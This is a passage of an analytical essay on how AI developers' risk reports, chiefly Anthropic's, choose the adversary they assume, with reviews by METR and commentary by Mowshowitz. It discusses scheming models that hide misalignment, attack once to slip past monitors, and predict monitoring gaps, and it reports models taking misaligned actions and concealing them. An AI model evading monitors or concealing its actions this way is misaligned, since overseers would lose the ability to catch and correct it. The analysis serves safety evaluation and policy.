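- unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it appears across a wide range of inputs
- unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context and is narrow enough for tests to miss
- misalignment that causes harm in some way not on the list
- misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose

For known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, the formula is

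Risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The three factors correspond roughly to willingness, ability and control. Anthropic described them in words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Has occurred, with low expected harm | Likely |
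| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to occur | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm, but with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic also rated the risk from engineered misalignment as low and considered its list of eight sufficient.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition but helps only if somebody can estimate the factors. He also doubts that the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is in the right place, because the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a scheming model might have one stable aim but act on it in only a few situations, so it would fit neither category well.

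He also objects to relying on the list of eight dangers, because dealing with them is weak evidence about any danger the developer didn't think of.

The August calculation also assumes a narrower adversary than the February report did. In February, Anthropic included harm that a model caused "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. If a model deleted the wrong company's records through a misunderstanding, the damage would not count, however severe. This exclusion makes the calculation clearer but means the two reports' ratings don't cover exactly the same risk.

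### One ability behind several claims

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and several of its other claims depend on this. For example, it treats the lack of evidence of pervasive misalignment as evidence that the models are not pervasively misaligned. That is reasonable only if a misaligned model would probably have failed to hide its misalignment.

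Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is hostile, and finds no sign of hostility. The chance falls to about 0.3% if a hostile model would have shown signs 95% of the time, but only to 4.5% if it would have shown them 10% of the time.

Anthropic's argument about safeguards also depends on the model having weak covert capabilities. Anthropic expects a harmful model to make many attempts, including many where monitoring applies, so that the monitors catch at least one and staff can respond. Repeated attempts can make up for a weak monitor. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50. But it has only a 5% chance of catching a model that waits for a good opportunity and tries once.

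As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would also fail if models did have strong covert capabilities. Multiplying probabilities as if the claims were independent can hide this dependence. The following invented numbers show how large the error can be.

| Covert capabilities | Chance that the model has them | Chance that it attempts serious harm | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Risk in this case |
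|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Weak | 90% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

Risk = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5%

An analyst might instead average each column separately before multiplying:

Average chance of an attempt = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 4.8%

Average chance of success = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%

4.8% × 5.9% ≈ 0.3%

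The second answer is only about a fifth of the first because a scheming model that is good at hiding what it does is both more likely to attack and more likely to succeed. Difficult inputs were a similar shared cause in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where they made the programs fail together.

Multiplying is correct if the second factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds once it has happened. In this example, 62.5% of attempts come from a model with strong covert capabilities, so an attempt succeeds about 32% of the time, and 4.8% × 32% is again 1.5%. Anthropic's formula is sound for the same reason, as long as the people estimating how much harm safeguards would prevent assume the kind of model that would cause that harm. If they assume a typical model, they will underestimate the risk.

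Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists, it has already gone undetected, which makes the safeguards less likely to be working.

Nearly 99% of the risk in the example comes from the 10% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities. Halving the success rate of a model with weak covert capabilities leaves the total risk at about 1.5%, while halving the success rate of a model with strong ones cuts it to about 0.8%. A developer who tests safeguards only against weak attackers may therefore improve them without reducing the total risk much. Even if the chance of strong covert capabilities were only 1%, that case would still account for nearly nine-tenths of the risk.

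### What the model knows about its monitors

Anthropic listed four limitations of its argument, each a way the real adversary could be stronger than the one it assumed. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or recognise tests more often. Their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger. Context-dependent misalignment might also be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected.

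Assumptions about what the adversary knows can also weaken a safety case. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some gaps in the company's internal monitoring. It adds that when it asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither named these gaps. That is some evidence that the models hadn't worked them out, but a model that wanted to exploit a gap would have good reason not to mention it. A case that relied on the model's ignorance would also depart from Kerckhoffs's principle.

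Test results give another reason for caution. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. If the filter discards real problems at random, repeated attempts will still tend to expose a harmful model, but if it tends to discard the same kinds of behaviour, more attempts of those kinds won't help expose it.

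### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low but not negligible". In April, after developing Claude Mythos Preview, it still considered the risk very low but higher than before. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively concealed what they were doing.

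In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised the rating because it had become more uncertain after those incidents became public.

Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it had become less certain about them. A loss of confidence can matter as much as a change in the argument. In the invented example, raising the chance of strong covert capabilities from 10% to 20% doubles the total risk to 3%, even if every other number stays the same.

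The incidents are a good reason to be more uncertain, even though the models weren't trying to hide. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found its own incidents only when it searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosures. If fairly open misbehaviour can go unnoticed, finding no evidence of hidden misbehaviour is less reassuring.

Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic could never have justified rating the overall risk "very low", because it rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would lean towards calling the overall risk medium. But he knows of no strict definition that separates very low, low and medium, so it is hard to show that either rating is wrong. Readers can tell from Anthropic's change which way its estimate moved, but not how far.

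### What outside reviewers could check

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other material. METR reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised version that it received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved the report in places.

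METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models speeding up research and development was very low. METR's reviewers did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). A safety case is meant to show that a risk is low, so it can fail even if the developer is right about the risk.

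How much a reviewer can check depends on access. METR worked under different conditions when it reviewed two sections of the August report.

| Section | Published | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
| Automated research | November | The internal version and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

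Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the adversary it assumes, but not whether the developer measured that adversary's abilities correctly. This is a serious limit because so many claims depend on the model's covert capabilities.

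Better access for reviewers doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers make faster progress. As with the NRC's secret threat details, the public can read the conclusions but can't check them.

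Reviewers can also test the safeguards directly. Mowshowitz reports that a METR staff member looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This suggests that Anthropic had found the worst weaknesses itself, but it also confirms that the monitoring had more severe weaknesses than the ones the METR staff member found.

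Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, which means that Anthropic asked a possible adversary to check the argument for trusting it. Claude raised the concern that models might have learned to do well on the alignment assessment without being better aligned. People can verify a criticism whatever the critic's motives, so this concern is much more useful than praise from Claude would have been.

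### Who should set the adversary?

Anthropic currently chooses the adversary it assumes, measures that adversary's abilities and rates the resulting risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

A developer knows more than anyone about its model, and it decides what the model can access. But it has a financial interest in assuming a weak adversary, because a stronger one requires more safeguards and may delay a release. Even a regulator's choice of adversary can come under suspicion, as the NRC's did in 2003.

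A dispute about the August report shows how much can depend on who makes the judgement, though it concerned the speed of AI research rather than misalignment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

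Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and few measurements of research speed could be that precise. Whoever interprets such a result therefore decides whether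 the warning applies. A developer estimating a model's covert capabilities would also be tempted to read an uncertain result as just below the level that requires more protection.

An outside body could instead assess several developers against the same threat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, looking at misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally. This makes companies easier to compare, but a developer that doesn't want the comparison can decline to take part.

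A regulator could instead issue a threat statement that every developer must follow, as nuclear regulators do. No company could then gain a competitive advantage by assuming a weaker adversary, and the public would know who was responsible for the choice. But a regulator would know less about the models than their developers do, and any safeguards it prescribed might not suit every company.

The regulator could set the assumptions about the adversary that nobody can measure well, such as whether the model is hostile and how much it knows about its safeguards. Developers would measure how well their models carry out particular harmful acts, and outside reviewers would check the measurements and the safety margin. A developer could still argue about its results, but it couldn't make its safety case easier by assuming that the model is friendly.

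Outside audits are starting in the United States before any such division exists. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. If those standards don't specify an adversary, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedures without checking whether those procedures would withstand a capable scheming model.

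Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested an external review of the August report.

### When should the assumption change?

Reviews on a fixed schedule catch gradual changes. In February 2026, Anthropic expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, much more often than governments usually review a design basis threat. But a schedule can still leave gaps. The August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR's verdict on its automated-research section came nearly four months after that date. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the length would have grown by about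 70% between the cutoff and the verdict.

A developer can reduce these gaps by also revising the adversary model whenever certain events happen.

| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Its abilities and its aims |
| More computing time for each task, or more copies | Its abilities, and how many copies could act together |
| New tools, files or network connections | Its access |
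| Publication or leak of details about the safeguards | Its knowledge |
| An incident or near miss, including at another company | Its aims, and the chance that monitoring would catch it |
| A model that passes an ability test every time | Whether to assume that ability instead of measuring it |

Developers have already used some of these triggers. Anthropic (2025) treated its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 as still applying to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5. It later committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. By then it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold, and doing so required more subjective assessments than it wanted.

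Developers can also widen a model's access in stages. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it internally, and first deployed it only in a limited way, in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but notes that it was much shorter than a full risk report, and that its evidence came mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. The limited deployment let Anthropic observe how the finished version behaved before giving it wider access.

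The incident trigger should cover new information about old incidents. When Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's July exercise with Mythos 5. AISI's later findings about that exercise are directly relevant to the adversary the report assumed.

Writing a new safety case after every event would take too long, since the pilot took six months. A developer can save effort by recording which assumptions each claim depends on. If a model gets a new network connection, for example, the developer may need to revise only the claims about access and monitoring. Evidence of stronger covert capabilities would require reconsidering almost every claim. Until the revision is finished, the developer could limit the model to the access the old case covered.

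The main objection to a regulator's threat statement is that it would go out of date quickly. The NRC's public rule, for example, lagged four years behind its 2003 revision. At the rate AISI estimated, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 1,200-fold in four years, so a rule that listed a model's abilities would be obsolete long before anyone revised it. Anthropic can revise its own policy without anyone else's permission, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the last of which was version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

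If a developer can easily change its rules, it can easily weaken them. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that developers may sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but wants them to meet a much higher standard when the change responds to something about to happen.

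A regulator could put the procedure for revising the assumed adversary into law and keep the description of the adversary in a separate document that officials can replace quickly. The law would specify who decides, which events require a revision, and what a developer may do during a revision. It could let a change to a stronger adversary take effect at once but delay any change to a weaker one until after the next model, so that nobody could lower the standard to fit a model already waiting for approval.
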